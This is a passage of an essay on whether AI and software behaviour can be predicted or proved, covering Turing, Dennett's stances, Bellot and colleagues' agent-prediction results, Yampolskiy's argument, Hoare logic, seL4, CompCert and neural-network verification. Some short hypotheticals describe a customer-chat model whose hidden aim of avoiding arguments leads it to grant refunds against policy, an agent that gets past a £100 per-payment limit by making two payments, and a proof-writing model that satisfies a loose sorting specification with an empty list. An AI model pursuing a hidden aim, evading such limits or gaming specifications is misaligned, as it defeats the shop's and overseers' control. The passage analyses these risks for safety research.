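For Rule 110 they found a reduction to Rule 0, under which every cell becomes 0 and stays 0. They admit that this is trivial. It works because the sequence 01010 can appear in the starting row but never afterwards. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) explain that every reduction to Rule 0 amounts to finding a pattern that never occurs. Their faster search covered groups of up to seven cells and found 56 new reductions between the simplest automata, all with groups of five or six cells. They do not know how to prove that a search has found every reduction.

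Israeli and Goldenfeld go further and argue that almost every cellular automaton has some simplified description at a large enough scale. This is a good argument against concluding from irreducibility that nothing about a complex system is predictable. But the predictable feature may not be one that anybody cares about. For example, knowing that 01010 will never appear in Rule 110 is of little use to someone who wants the result of a calculation run on it.

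Israeli and Goldenfeld also describe a system that runs Rules 110 and 128 side by side, as letters and digits in the same cells. The letters are as hard to predict as anything a computer can do, but the digits are easy to predict. Many products that use a language model have the same structure. If an ordinary program cuts every reply off at 500 words, anyone can predict that no reply will be longer, even though it may be impossible to foresee the words without running the model. The predictable feature here comes from the part that a programmer wrote. People also expect, usually correctly, that a model will reply in the language of the question, because they have seen models do it before. Nobody has derived this from the weights in the way that Israeli and Goldenfeld derived Rule 128 from Rule 146.

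## Predicting from past behaviour or from aims

Someone who expects a language model to answer a French question in French relies on how models have behaved before. People predict dogs, trains and colleagues in the same way, without following what happens inside them. Turing thought nobody could predict the replies of his small program, which answered one sixteen-figure number with another, from its earlier replies.

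### Turing's sixteen-figure program

The program used 1,000 units of storage on the Manchester computer and returned each output within two seconds. Turing challenged anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the output for an untried number.

Turing was answering people who argued that human beings cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. He agreed that nobody could write down rules of conduct for every situation, since even a rule about traffic lights fails if red and green come on together. But he thought people might still obey laws of behaviour that no one has found, and he used the program to show that failing to find such laws does not prove there are none. The program follows a rule, but an observer who got a reply every two seconds for a thousand years, the period Turing allowed for the search, would collect only about 16 billion replies, or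 fewer than two for every million possible inputs.

Anyone with the program's text could work out a reply with pencil and paper, given enough patience. The challenge is hard only for people who see nothing but the replies.

Past replies never logically determine the next one, because many rules fit everything observed so far but give different answers for the next case. Prediction from experience works when the predictor has a good idea of which rules are likely. A customer who knows that a shop refunded a kettle after 15 days will expect it to refund one after 14, because shops don't have rules that skip a day. Such knowledge doesn't help with the sixteen-figure program, which Turing presumably wrote to scramble its input.

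### Dennett's three stances

In *The Intentional Stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one predicts from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what its maker intended, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing how it keeps time. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as if it had beliefs and aims, and expects it to do whatever would serve those aims if the beliefs were true. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) illustrates the intentional stance with a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. Describing the bear this way helps people anticipate how bears might act as the climate changes, whatever the bear's actual mental processes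 are.

All three stances work for a thermostat. An old-fashioned one contains a strip of two metals that bends as it cools and closes a switch, so one can predict its behaviour from physics. It is easier to predict from the design that, with the dial at 20, the heating will come on below 20 degrees. One can also say that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that it is at 18, but this predicts nothing beyond what the design already does.

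The physical stance is impractical for predicting a chess program's moves, since nobody can follow the charges in billions of transistors. The design stance means reading the code. That may show how long the program will search before it moves, but finding the move would require carrying out the search, which amounts to running the program. The intentional stance gives a quick answer in many positions. If you leave your queen where the program can safely capture it, the program will do so, assuming it plays well. If a bug makes it overlook queens on the edge of the board, someone has to read the code to see why, and if the computer overheats, the code won't explain the failure.

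The design stance still works for the parts of a language model that people wrote, such as the sampling code, but nobody designed the weights. For those, we can use a weaker version that is common in biology. Nobody designed the heart, but natural selection favoured hearts that pump blood, so we expect the next heart to pump blood too. Similarly, training favoured weights that did well on the examples, so we can expect a model to do well on similar cases. But this only predicts behaviour in typical cases. The refund network still refuses a refund for the coat, even though training would favour weights that follow the shop's rule.

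The intentional stance carries over best to language models, because it never depended on there being a designer, but it is hard to know which aims to assume. The rules of chess define a chess program's aim. A user can ask a language model to play a pirate, a tax adviser or a chess opponent who loses on purpose, and assuming a different aim gives the best predictions for each role. The predictor usually has to infer the aim from past behaviour, which is a milder form of Turing's problem.

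### What an observer can rule out

Bellot and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, asked how much an agent's past behaviour reveals about its decisions in a new situation. They used structural causal models, which list variables and give each one a rule for computing its value from other variables and from unobserved background factors. The background factors have probabilities, and no variable may depend on itself, even indirectly. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged. Setting h1 to zero in the refund network is an example.

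They assume that an AI acts as if it had a structural causal model of its surroundings, called its world model, and that it always makes the decision with the best expected result according to that model. They don't claim that anything inside the AI looks like this. They call the AI "grounded" in an environment if its world model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every possible decision there. An observer who has watched the AI knows these probabilities too, but doesn't know the world model. Then something in the environment changes, and the observer tries to predict what the AI will do.

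The AI is *weakly predictable* in the new situation if at least one decision is not the best under any world model consistent with the observations. The observer can then be certain that the AI won't make that decision. The AI is *strongly predictable* if the same decision is the best under all those world models, so the observer knows what the AI will do. Weak predictability is enough for some safety purposes, provided that the observer can rule out the dangerous decision.

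Their simplest example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, which neither the AI nor the observer can tell apart. Blood pressure is either 0 or 1, and an outcome of 1 means the patient gets well. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at 1. The last four columns of the table give the outcomes with this drug under two world models.

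| Patient type | Blood pressure without the drug | A | B | A with drug, model 1 | B with drug, model 1 | A with drug, model 2 | B with drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Share who get well | | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

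Without the drug, the two world models agree completely, so an AI with either one would prescribe B, and an observer could not tell which it had, however long they watched. With the drug, an AI with model 1 would still prescribe B, but an AI with model 2 would switch to A. The observer can't rule out either treatment, so the AI is not even weakly predictable.

The models differ only on types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure was 0 without the drug. Nobody has seen these patients with a blood pressure of 1, so the observations don't limit what a world model implies about them. The drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4. Together, these two types give B an advantage of 0.2, because type 1, a fifth of all patients, gets well only with B. Types 2, 3 and 5 make up three fifths of patients and might all do better with A or all do better with B, so B's total advantage could be anything from -0.4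 to 0.8.

In a case this simple, the observer can rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's known advantage is larger than the share of patients whom nobody has seen in the new condition. Here B's known advantage is 0.2 and that share is 0.6, so the observer cannot rule out A. If nine patients in ten had already had a blood pressure of 1 and B's known advantage had still been 0.2, the observer could have ruled out A. Because there are only two treatments, the AI would then also have been strongly predictable.

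Observing the AI in several environments narrows the range. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, and not what, no amount of earlier observation can rule out any decision. Bellot and colleagues also prove that we cannot tell from behaviour whether an AI is fair according to its own world model, meaning that in that model a person would have done equally well as a member of another group. Any behaviour is consistent with a world model that meets this condition.

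These results assume that the AI is grounded, that it always picks the best decision, that the observer knows what it is trying to maximise, and that the observer has data on the results of every decision, including those the AI normally avoids. Weakening the assumptions widens the range. If the AI's probabilities can be wrong by up to 0.1 in total, the lower limit on B's advantage falls from -0.4 to about -0.55. If the AI instead pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure at least 90 per cent of the time when that measure is good, the lower limit is -0.64. If nothing is known about how the two are related, the lower limit is -1, and the observations don't narrow the range at all. A guarantee that an AI will avoid some decision therefore depends on idealised assumptions, but the failure in the example does not.

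The observer in these theorems wants certainty, and so treats every world model that fits the data as possible. A doctor who found model 2 medically far-fetched could reasonably bet on B. The observer also sees only the AI's behaviour. Bellot and colleagues show that even partial knowledge of the causal structure narrows the range, and someone who could read the AI's world model wouldn't need a range. Anyone can do the equivalent for the refund program by reading three lines of code.

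### Knowing the result but not the moves

An observer can sometimes predict where an agent will end up without working out which decision is best. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, imagines the world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their levels apart, so his guess at the next move would be the same for both. But he can still test his belief that Kasparov is better, because it implies that Kasparov will probably win.

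He also describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he confidently predicts that they will arrive. He needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the roads, but he doesn't need to know where in the city they start.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes a state of mind in which we become less confident about an agent's exact actions as it gets more intelligent, but more confident about what those actions will lead to. The term comes from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell told him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else" and rejected it.

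Several readers thought there was nothing special about this. One commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that everybody knows a pinball will end up in the hole, even though nobody can calculate its path off the bumpers. A commenter on a later thread, *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, made the same point about coins: each toss is unpredictable, but the share of heads after many tosses will be close to half. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) added that the moves of an opponent who plays at random are also surprising, and the result of that game is predictable too.

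Arbital describes a thought experiment that separates the cases. Before each move by Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, you give a probability for every legal move. A second player, RandomBlue, then draws its moves at random from your probabilities. Your probabilities for each turn are the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue. If you gave a total of 2 per cent on each turn to moves that are blunders, RandomBlue has a 55 per cent chance of making at least one blunder in forty moves. An unexpected move by Deep Blue probably has a merit you missed, while an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably just bad.

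The odds for each coin toss or pinball bounce are enough to work out the overall result, but your odds for each of Deep Blue's moves would lead you to the wrong result, so you need to know that it chooses its moves in order to win. This is a good answer to the objections, but there is nothing mysterious about it. Another commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* observed that the same is true of every control system. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees can predict the temperature for months ahead, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The temperature is predictable because the thermostat switches the heating on and off as needed to keep the room at 20.

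Predicting a room's temperature from the thermostat's aim can fail if the heater is too weak for a very cold night, or if someone has secretly set the dial to 15. The predictor has to know both the system's aim and whether the system can achieve it in the circumstances. In Kasparov's case, the rules of chess fix the aim, and his record made his competence clear.

Now suppose the shop puts a language model in charge of its customer chat. In a thousand conversations, it grants refunds within 30 days and refuses them afterwards, and the customers it refuses accept this politely. The manager concludes that the model aims to follow the refund policy, but the conversations would have gone the same way if it aimed to avoid arguments. The manager will find out which aim it has when a customer starts shouting about a refund on day 31, because a model that aims to avoid arguments would then have a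 reason to grant the refund. Making the model more competent wouldn't solve this problem, since a model with that aim would only get better at avoiding arguments.

A correct prediction of the result still leaves out whatever the aim doesn't determine. Yudkowsky can predict from the friend's aim that the friend will get him to the airport, but not whether the friend will drive through a red light on the way.

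### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its objectives, even if its final goals are known. The proof is short:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which is by definition smarter than any person.
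2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. This contradicts the definition, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

Step 3 doesn't follow if the person has help. Someone can predict a chess program's every move by running a copy of it on a second laptop, without getting any better at chess. One could reply that the person and the laptop together are as good as the program. But then the conclusion is only that people can't predict such a system unaided, and Turing's suggestion of using another digital computer is unaffected. The copy may be no faster than the original, but speed isn't part of the proof.

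The proof also requires the person to predict every decision. Someone who could foresee 39 of a stronger player's 40 moves might still lose because of the fortieth. The subtitle of the 2020 journal version of *Unpredictability of AI* makes this clearer by specifying "All Actions". According to Arbital, the argument can break down, even for a superintelligence, in a domain so simple and closed that we already know the best play. For example, any careful adult can predict that a perfect player at noughts and crosses will block a line of two.

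Yampolskiy notes that Deep Blue's developers didn't know what it would play next. Deep Blue was largely a conventional program, written by people who understood its search procedure. Unpredictability that comes from superior skill therefore affects programs as well as learned models, and can't explain the difference in predictability between them. Skill also isn't the only source of unpredictability. Yampolskiy suggests estimating how much a system will surprise us from the difference in intelligence between it and the predictor, but this method fails for Turing's sixteen-figure program, which is hard to predict even though it has no intelligence.

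He accepts that statistical predictions can be better than chance and that we can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps. Yet he concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", which is more than he has proved. If the shop's till cannot pay out more than £100 at a time, no single payment will exceed £100, however clever the agent operating it. Similarly, a 500-word cut-off limits the length of replies even when nobody can foresee what they will say.

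But the choice of property matters a great deal. A limit on each payment is the wrong property for a manager who wants to limit the shop's total losses, because the agent could still make two payments of £90. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital on this danger, called strong cognitive uncontainability, in which an agent may know facts that we don't and use them in strategies that we wouldn't recognise in advance as successful. A limit on payments reliably protects the shop only against the ways of losing money that somebody thought of.

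The replies Yampolskiy quotes address Vinge's older and broader claim that the future is unknowable once there are minds greater than ours. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought some things would remain predictable. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and competing agents to behave in line with economic rationality. He also suggested that anyone who knew the values of the superintelligence's creators could roughly predict what the world would come to look like. The physicist Michael Nielsen called it ridiculous to claim that we can make no useful predictions, and proposed starting with what the laws of physics exclude. Arbital's contributors also argue from physical limits, saying that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. But they also give the counterargument that people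 in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, even though their brains were the same as ours.

Nielsen's exclusions are the safest of these predictions, but they rule out very little that anyone would worry about. Bostrom's predictions are more informative, but they depend on knowing the agents' aims, so they have the same weakness as the manager's confidence in the customer chat.

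The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies AI safety, hopes to predict particular properties of a model without guessing at its aims. ARC wants to estimate from the weights how often a model will do something rare and unacceptable, even if it has never done so in any test. This is still a research goal. The method would not try to predict each action, in keeping with Yampolskiy's argument. Unlike an observer who only watches behaviour, it would use the machine's contents, which Turing withheld from his challengers.

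## Proving what a particular system will do

Someone who has a program's full text can sometimes prove a statement about every possible run of the program without running it. In *How can we reason about software?*, Leroy (2021) traces the idea to papers by Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969.

### Packing mugs into boxes

In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Hoare makes claims that computer scientists now write as {P} Q {R}. Such a claim, called a Hoare triple, means that if condition P is true before program Q starts, condition R will be true when Q finishes. An example is {x = A} x ← x + 1 {x = A + 1}.

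Hoare's rule proves the triple by working backwards from the condition that should be true afterwards, x = A + 1. Replacing x in that condition with x + 1, the expression that the instruction assigns to it, gives x + 1 = A + 1, which is the same as x = A. The triple is therefore true for any number A.

Loops are harder, because the number of repetitions depends on the input. Hoare's example divides a whole number x by another whole number y through repeated subtraction:

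```
r ← x
q ← 0
while r >= y:
    r ← r - y
    q ← q + 1
```

One can think of this as packing x mugs into boxes that hold y mugs each, where r is the number of loose mugs and q is the number of full boxes. With 17 mugs and boxes of five, the run goes like this:

| | Loose mugs (r) | Full boxes (q) | r + 5q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| After pass 1 | 12 | 1 | 17 |
| After pass 2 | 7 | 2 | 17 |
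| After pass 3 | 2 | 3 | 17 |

The last column never changes, because packing a mug doesn't destroy it. A statement that stays true however often a loop repeats is called an invariant. Here the invariant is x = r + y × q, and the proof takes three steps:

1. Before the first pass, r = x and q = 0, so r + y × q = x.
2. Suppose the invariant is true at the start of a pass. The pass lowers r by y and raises q by 1, so the new total is (r - y) + y × (q + 1). This equals r + y × q, which is still x.
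3. The loop ends only when r is less than y.

So whenever the program finishes, x = r + y × q and r is less than y, which means that q is the quotient and r the remainder. The proof covers every pair of whole numbers from zero upwards. Testing every pair of 32-bit numbers would take about 1.8 × 10^19 runs, or nearly 600 years at a billion runs a second.

Hoare points out that his rules don't show that a program finishes. If each box holds zero mugs, r never falls and the loop runs forever. If each box holds at least one mug, the loop does finish, but proving this takes a separate argument. Since r falls by at least one on every pass and never drops below zero, there can be at most x passes.

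No method can correctly judge every triple. The triple {true} Q {0 = 1} is true only if Q never finishes, since 0 never equals 1, so a method that could judge every triple would solve the halting problem. Hoare's paper opens with the claim that, in principle, deduction from a program's text can reveal all its properties, which is too strong if it means that some method always works. For a new loop, somebody usually has to think of the invariant. Hoare's fully formal proof for these five lines of code has twelve lines, and he called it "excessively tedious".

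### The seL4 kernel

The largest proofs about software are many thousands of lines long. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes one for a kernel, the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware. A mistake in the kernel can undermine every other program on the machine.

The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and designing and writing it took about 2.2 person-years. The proof has 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into general tools that other projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take six person-years.

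They began with an abstract specification, which states what the kernel does in response to each request but not how. They put a second, more detailed specification below it, and the C code below that. They then proved that whenever the C code takes the kernel from one state to another, the abstract specification allows a matching step. Any Hoare triple proved about the abstract specification is therefore also true of the C code. A program called Isabelle checked the whole proof.

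Most of the effort went into proving more than 150 invariants. One is that the thread that runs when there is nothing to do is always marked idle. Another is that in a list whose entries point both forwards and backwards, the backward pointers are correct. Each invariant had to stay true after every kernel operation, even one unrelated to the list.

Klein and colleagues write that "we can predict precisely how the kernel will behave in every possible situation". If their assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an infinite loop, whatever programs run on it. The proof allows those programs to do anything within their power, including attacking the kernel. The proof doesn't require determinism either, because the model leaves much of the hardware's behaviour open and the proof covers all the possibilities.

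The designers also made the kernel easier to verify. It runs on a single processor and mostly ignores interruptions from devices while it works, because proofs are much harder for programs that do several things at once. Few existing programs meet such conditions.

Student projects and work on a version for another processor revealed 16 defects in the C code before its proof began in earnest, and the proof revealed another 144.

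The proof still depends on the hardware, the assembly code, the start-up code and the C compiler all being correct, which Klein and colleagues assumed. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* puts the verified part at 7,500 lines of C, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. The proof files had grown to about 500,000 lines by 2015, partly because the kernel kept changing. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report keeping the proof up to date through almost a decade of changes.

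Klein and colleagues also concede that a cynic could say the kernel has exactly the same bugs as its specification. They answer that errors in the specification are easier for a person to spot than errors in the C code, because the specification uses simpler concepts and is a third of the length when both are in the same notation.

### Testing compilers with random programs

A program that has been proved correct can still misbehave if the compiler translates it wrongly. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues measured how common such mistakes are. They wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, then compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. The C standard leaves the meaning of some programs open, but Csmith only generates programs with a single meaning, so if the outputs differed, at least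 one compiler was wrong.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing in which more than 325 unknown bugs were reported to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, mistranslated a five-line function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so that it returned true.

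One of the 11 was CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022), the proof establishes that if CompCert succeeds in translating a program, and the program does nothing that the C standard leaves undefined, the translation has the same observable behaviour as the original.

Csmith nevertheless found mistakes in CompCert. Six silent mistranslations came from the part that first reads the C code, which the proof did not then cover. Two other bugs produced an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits available. The proof relied on a mathematical description of the PowerPC processor, and the description had left out that limit. (The next program in the chain caught the error.)

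Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's optimising stages, the part of a compiler where most of the GCC bugs and many of the others turned up. After CompCert's developers extended the proof, Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing a new version and found no mistranslation. It was the only one of the 11 compilers in which they found none.

The gap later narrowed. Regehr, one of the creators of Csmith, ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1. He found no errors in CompCert, and GCC made only one mistake in the first million and none in the second. On programs like these, an unproved compiler that developers have tested and repaired for years can do almost as well. But a proof covers whatever its theorem mentions, whether or not anyone has tested it. The version of Csmith that Yang and colleagues used could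 not generate text strings, numbers with decimal fractions or functions that call themselves, so even six years of clean tests gave no evidence about how a compiler handles those.

Monniaux and Boulmé list what CompCert's users must still trust, including Coq, the proof checker used for the Busy Beaver proof, and the tool that turns Coq code into a program that can run. People have found about one critical bug a year in Coq. They also show how a mismatch between Coq and the running program could make a theorem useless. A Coq function always gives the same result for the same input, so one can prove that two identical calls give equal results. But if someone links the function to outside code that returns the number of times it has been called, the two calls return different numbers, and the theorem is false for the running program. Monniaux and Boulmé think such gaps are very unlikely to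 affect CompCert by accident.

### Fetzer's objection

The bug involving the 16-bit limit illustrates an objection that the philosopher James Fetzer raised in *Program verification* (1988). Fetzer accepted that people can prove things about algorithms, which are abstract. But he argued that a running program is part of a physical process, and that knowledge of physical processes depends on experience. He concluded that a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance by proof was "not even a theoretical possibility".

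In a letter titled *Editorial Process Verification*, ten computer scientists (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and argued that nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer replied that Hoare had. Hoare's paper partly supports both sides. He claims in the first sentence that deduction can reveal all the consequences of running a program, but later says that this also requires a correct compiler and correct hardware, and that even then the reliability of the electronics limits our confidence.

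The mathematician Jon Barwise gave a more useful reply in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He agreed that the theorems concern a mathematical model of the computer, and he called confusing a model with the thing it represents the "Fallacy of Identification". But all applied mathematics has a gap between model and reality. Engineers calculate the load on a bridge from a model of the bridge, and the calculation is still useful. Barwise thought that models of computers were better than most, since people build computers and know quite well how they work.

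Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a short refutation of the claim that verification is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if the specification is true of everything, every program meets it and the proof takes one line. This refutes the literal claim, but Fetzer was discussing guarantees that people might rely on, and nobody would rely on a proof that holds for every program.

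Paulson (2025) argues in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that the objection only works against someone who thinks proofs make testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4 still test how fast the kernel is, whether its unproved parts work, and whether the specification describes what they wanted. Paulson also explains why tests can't replace the proof. After driving a car for an hour, an experienced driver can guess how it will handle on a hill. But a computer system can pass its tests and still fail under one very specific condition, like a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

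As Fetzer argued, proofs don't give certainty about physical machines, but if he thought this left them with little practical value, he was mistaken. Csmith found bugs in every other compiler it tested, but none in the part of CompCert that the proof covered. The silent mistranslations it did find in CompCert came from outside that part.

### Bounds on the refund network

Hoare's method does not require that a person wrote the code. The refund network from the first section is six lines of arithmetic, and one can prove properties of it by working out the range of values each line can produce.

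For all purchases up to 15 days old that cost up to £50, d and p are both between 0 and 0.5. The sum inside h1 is largest when both are 0.5, which gives 1.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 - 1.2 = -0.35. The sum is therefore always negative, so h1 is always 0. The sum inside h2 is at most 0.3 × 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.5 - 1.3 = -0.4, so h2 is always 0 too. With h1 and h2 both 0, y is always 0.5. This proves that the network refunds every one of these purchases.

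The shop's rule is meant to cover the whole range of d and p between 0 and 1. Over that range, both sums can reach 0.5, so h1 and h2 are each between 0 and 0.5. The smallest value this allows for y is 0.5 - 1.1 × 0.5 - 0.9 × 0.5 = -0.5. Since that is below zero, the proof fails. The claim is false, because the network refused the coat with d and p both at 0.9, but the failed proof alone doesn't show this.

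The same calculation can show where the network is reliable. If d and p are at most 0.85, h1 is at most 0.245, h2 is at most 0.23 and y is at least 0.02. The network therefore refunds every purchase up to 25 days old and up to £85. The proof doesn't require knowing what h1 or h2 means. This useful part of the network's behaviour is now as certain as that of the three-line program, even though the network is still hard to understand.

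These bounds are exact because, in this network, a higher price or a later return never raises y, and both intermediate quantities are largest in the same case. For most networks the bounds are not exact. Suppose that h1 = max(0, d), h2 = max(0, d) and y = 0.1 + h1 - h2. Then y is always 0.1. But if d can be anything from 0 to 1, the method only shows that y is between -0.9 and 1.1, because it allows for the impossible case in which h1 is 0 while h2 is 1.

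One remedy is to divide the range of d into twenty pieces. Within each piece, h1 and h2 differ by at most 0.05, so y is at least 0.05 and the proof works. But with 100 inputs instead of one, dividing each range into twenty pieces gives about 10^130 combinations.

### Why larger networks are harder

Another approach is to split the problem into cases. Each max(0, ...) unit either outputs zero or passes its sum through unchanged. Once we fix which one every unit does, the whole network is a single linear formula, and standard methods can quickly find its smallest value. The refund network has two units, so there are four cases. A network with 300 units has up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

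Better methods avoid checking most of the cases, but they have limits. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying networks of this kind is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. Verification is in this class because a single forward pass can confirm that an input is a counterexample. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

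The proof translates puzzles in logic into networks. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then "a or b or c" is 1 - max(0, 1 - a - b - c), which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. Adding up many such units gives a network whose output reaches a certain value only if some choice of true and false satisfies a long list of conditions. (A few more units exclude inputs that are neither 0 nor 1.) Finding out whether the output can reach that value solves the puzzle, and nobody knows a method that always solves such puzzles quickly.

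This result covers the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to verify than networks built to encode puzzles. Katz and colleagues also verified properties of an experimental system for avoiding collisions between aircraft, whose networks had 300 units each.

Researchers have since held a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, to compare verification tools. In the sixth, in 2025, eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems and had to fix their tools' settings before they saw the final test problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The seventh, held in Lisbon in 2026, aimed to compare the tools' speed and how well they handle larger networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

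In a typical problem, the tool receives a network that classifies images and one photograph. It must prove that no change to the pixels within some small limit will change the label, or find a change that does. One of the largest networks in past competitions was VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The problems set for it allowed changes to selected pixels. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16.

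Language models are hard to verify for reasons besides their size. They repeatedly multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and multiplying such quantities loosens simple bounds much more than adding them does. They also produce text through a long series of forward passes, so a bound that is slightly loose after one pass may be useless after a thousand.

### When nobody can write the specification

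A proof also needs a precise statement of what the system should do, so faster tools alone would not be enough. For the division program, this statement was a single line of algebra, and for seL4 it was a 4,900-line specification that took about four person-months to write. Nobody knows how to write such a specification for an instruction such as "answer the customer helpfully".

Correct behaviour is hard to specify even for images, because no one has a formula that picks out exactly the grids of pixels that show a cat. Researchers instead specify that small changes to a picture of a cat should not change its label. This requirement is sensible, but it does not ensure that the labels are correct. A network that labels every picture "dog" meets it, and a network that meets it for every photograph in a test set can still label the next cat a dog.

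Ordinary software also often lacks a precise specification. Yang and colleagues blame many compiler bugs on optimisations that depend on conditions nobody wrote down exactly. But a programmer who writes code without a specification still has to decide what happens in each case the code distinguishes, and others can read those decisions and object to them. People often train a model because they can't spell out those decisions. If the shop could say exactly what a helpful reply is, it could at least check the replies, though it might still want a language model to write them, since recognising a good answer can be easier than producing one.

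A second language model that judges whether replies are helpful could serve as the specification, and one could then prove that the first model's replies always pass. But the judge is itself a learned model. If it rates confident nonsense as helpful, the proof would be valid even for a chatbot that produces such replies.

Narrower requirements, such as the till's £100 limit on each payment, are easier to write down. The shop can guarantee the limit without proving anything about the model's weights, as long as it proves that the few lines of ordinary code that enforce the limit are correct and makes sure that the model has no other way to reach the money.

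### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed extending this kind of proof to the effects that AI systems have on the world. Their scheme uses a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification under the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, for example that the shop's agent has less than a one in 10,000 chance of losing more than £1,000 in a week.

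Andrew Dickson replied the same year, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs are about symbols, not the world. He added that the dangers people worry about most involve things such as human bodies and societies, which nobody can model or measure in enough detail.

Fetzer's objection applies here too, and is harder to answer. Barwise could defend models of computers on the grounds that people build and understand computers, but that defence doesn't extend to a model of the shop's customers. If a new kind of fraud is missing from the world model, the one-in-10,000 guarantee doesn't cover it. An agent that searches hard for profitable actions is also likely to find some that look good only because the world model is wrong about them.

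The proposal is more convincing where the system's environment is also software. An agent that moves entries in a ledger or edits source code works in an environment with known rules, so the world model can be nearly exact. The specification is still a problem, but people have experience writing them for ledgers and compilers.

There has been more progress on a related approach, in which a language model writes an ordinary program together with a proof that the program is correct. Nobody then needs to prove anything about the model. Monniaux and Boulmé explain why this is safe in the proof assistant Coq. A small central program checks every finished proof and rejects the bad ones, so it doesn't matter how unreliable the method that produced them is.

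*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, tested how often language models could take a formal specification and produce code with a proof that the checker accepted. They succeeded on 82 per cent of the problems in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in much of the proof automatically. The figure was 44 per cent for Verus, a tool for the language Rust, and 27 per cent for Lean, where the author has to supply more of the proof. Most of these problems were far smaller than an operating-system kernel such as seL4. But proving seL4 correct took about nine times as much labour as writing it, and such models could take over this kind of work.

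The result would be a program that people can read, with a theorem about what it does on every input, even though an unpredictable system wrote it. This only helps with tasks that a conventional program can do and that someone can specify. It also makes mistakes in the specification more serious, because a model that searches for anything the checker will accept may find a solution nobody wanted. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof is very short. To exclude that program, someone has to notice that the output must also contain the same numbers as the input.

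## Experiments that repeat a run or change it slightly

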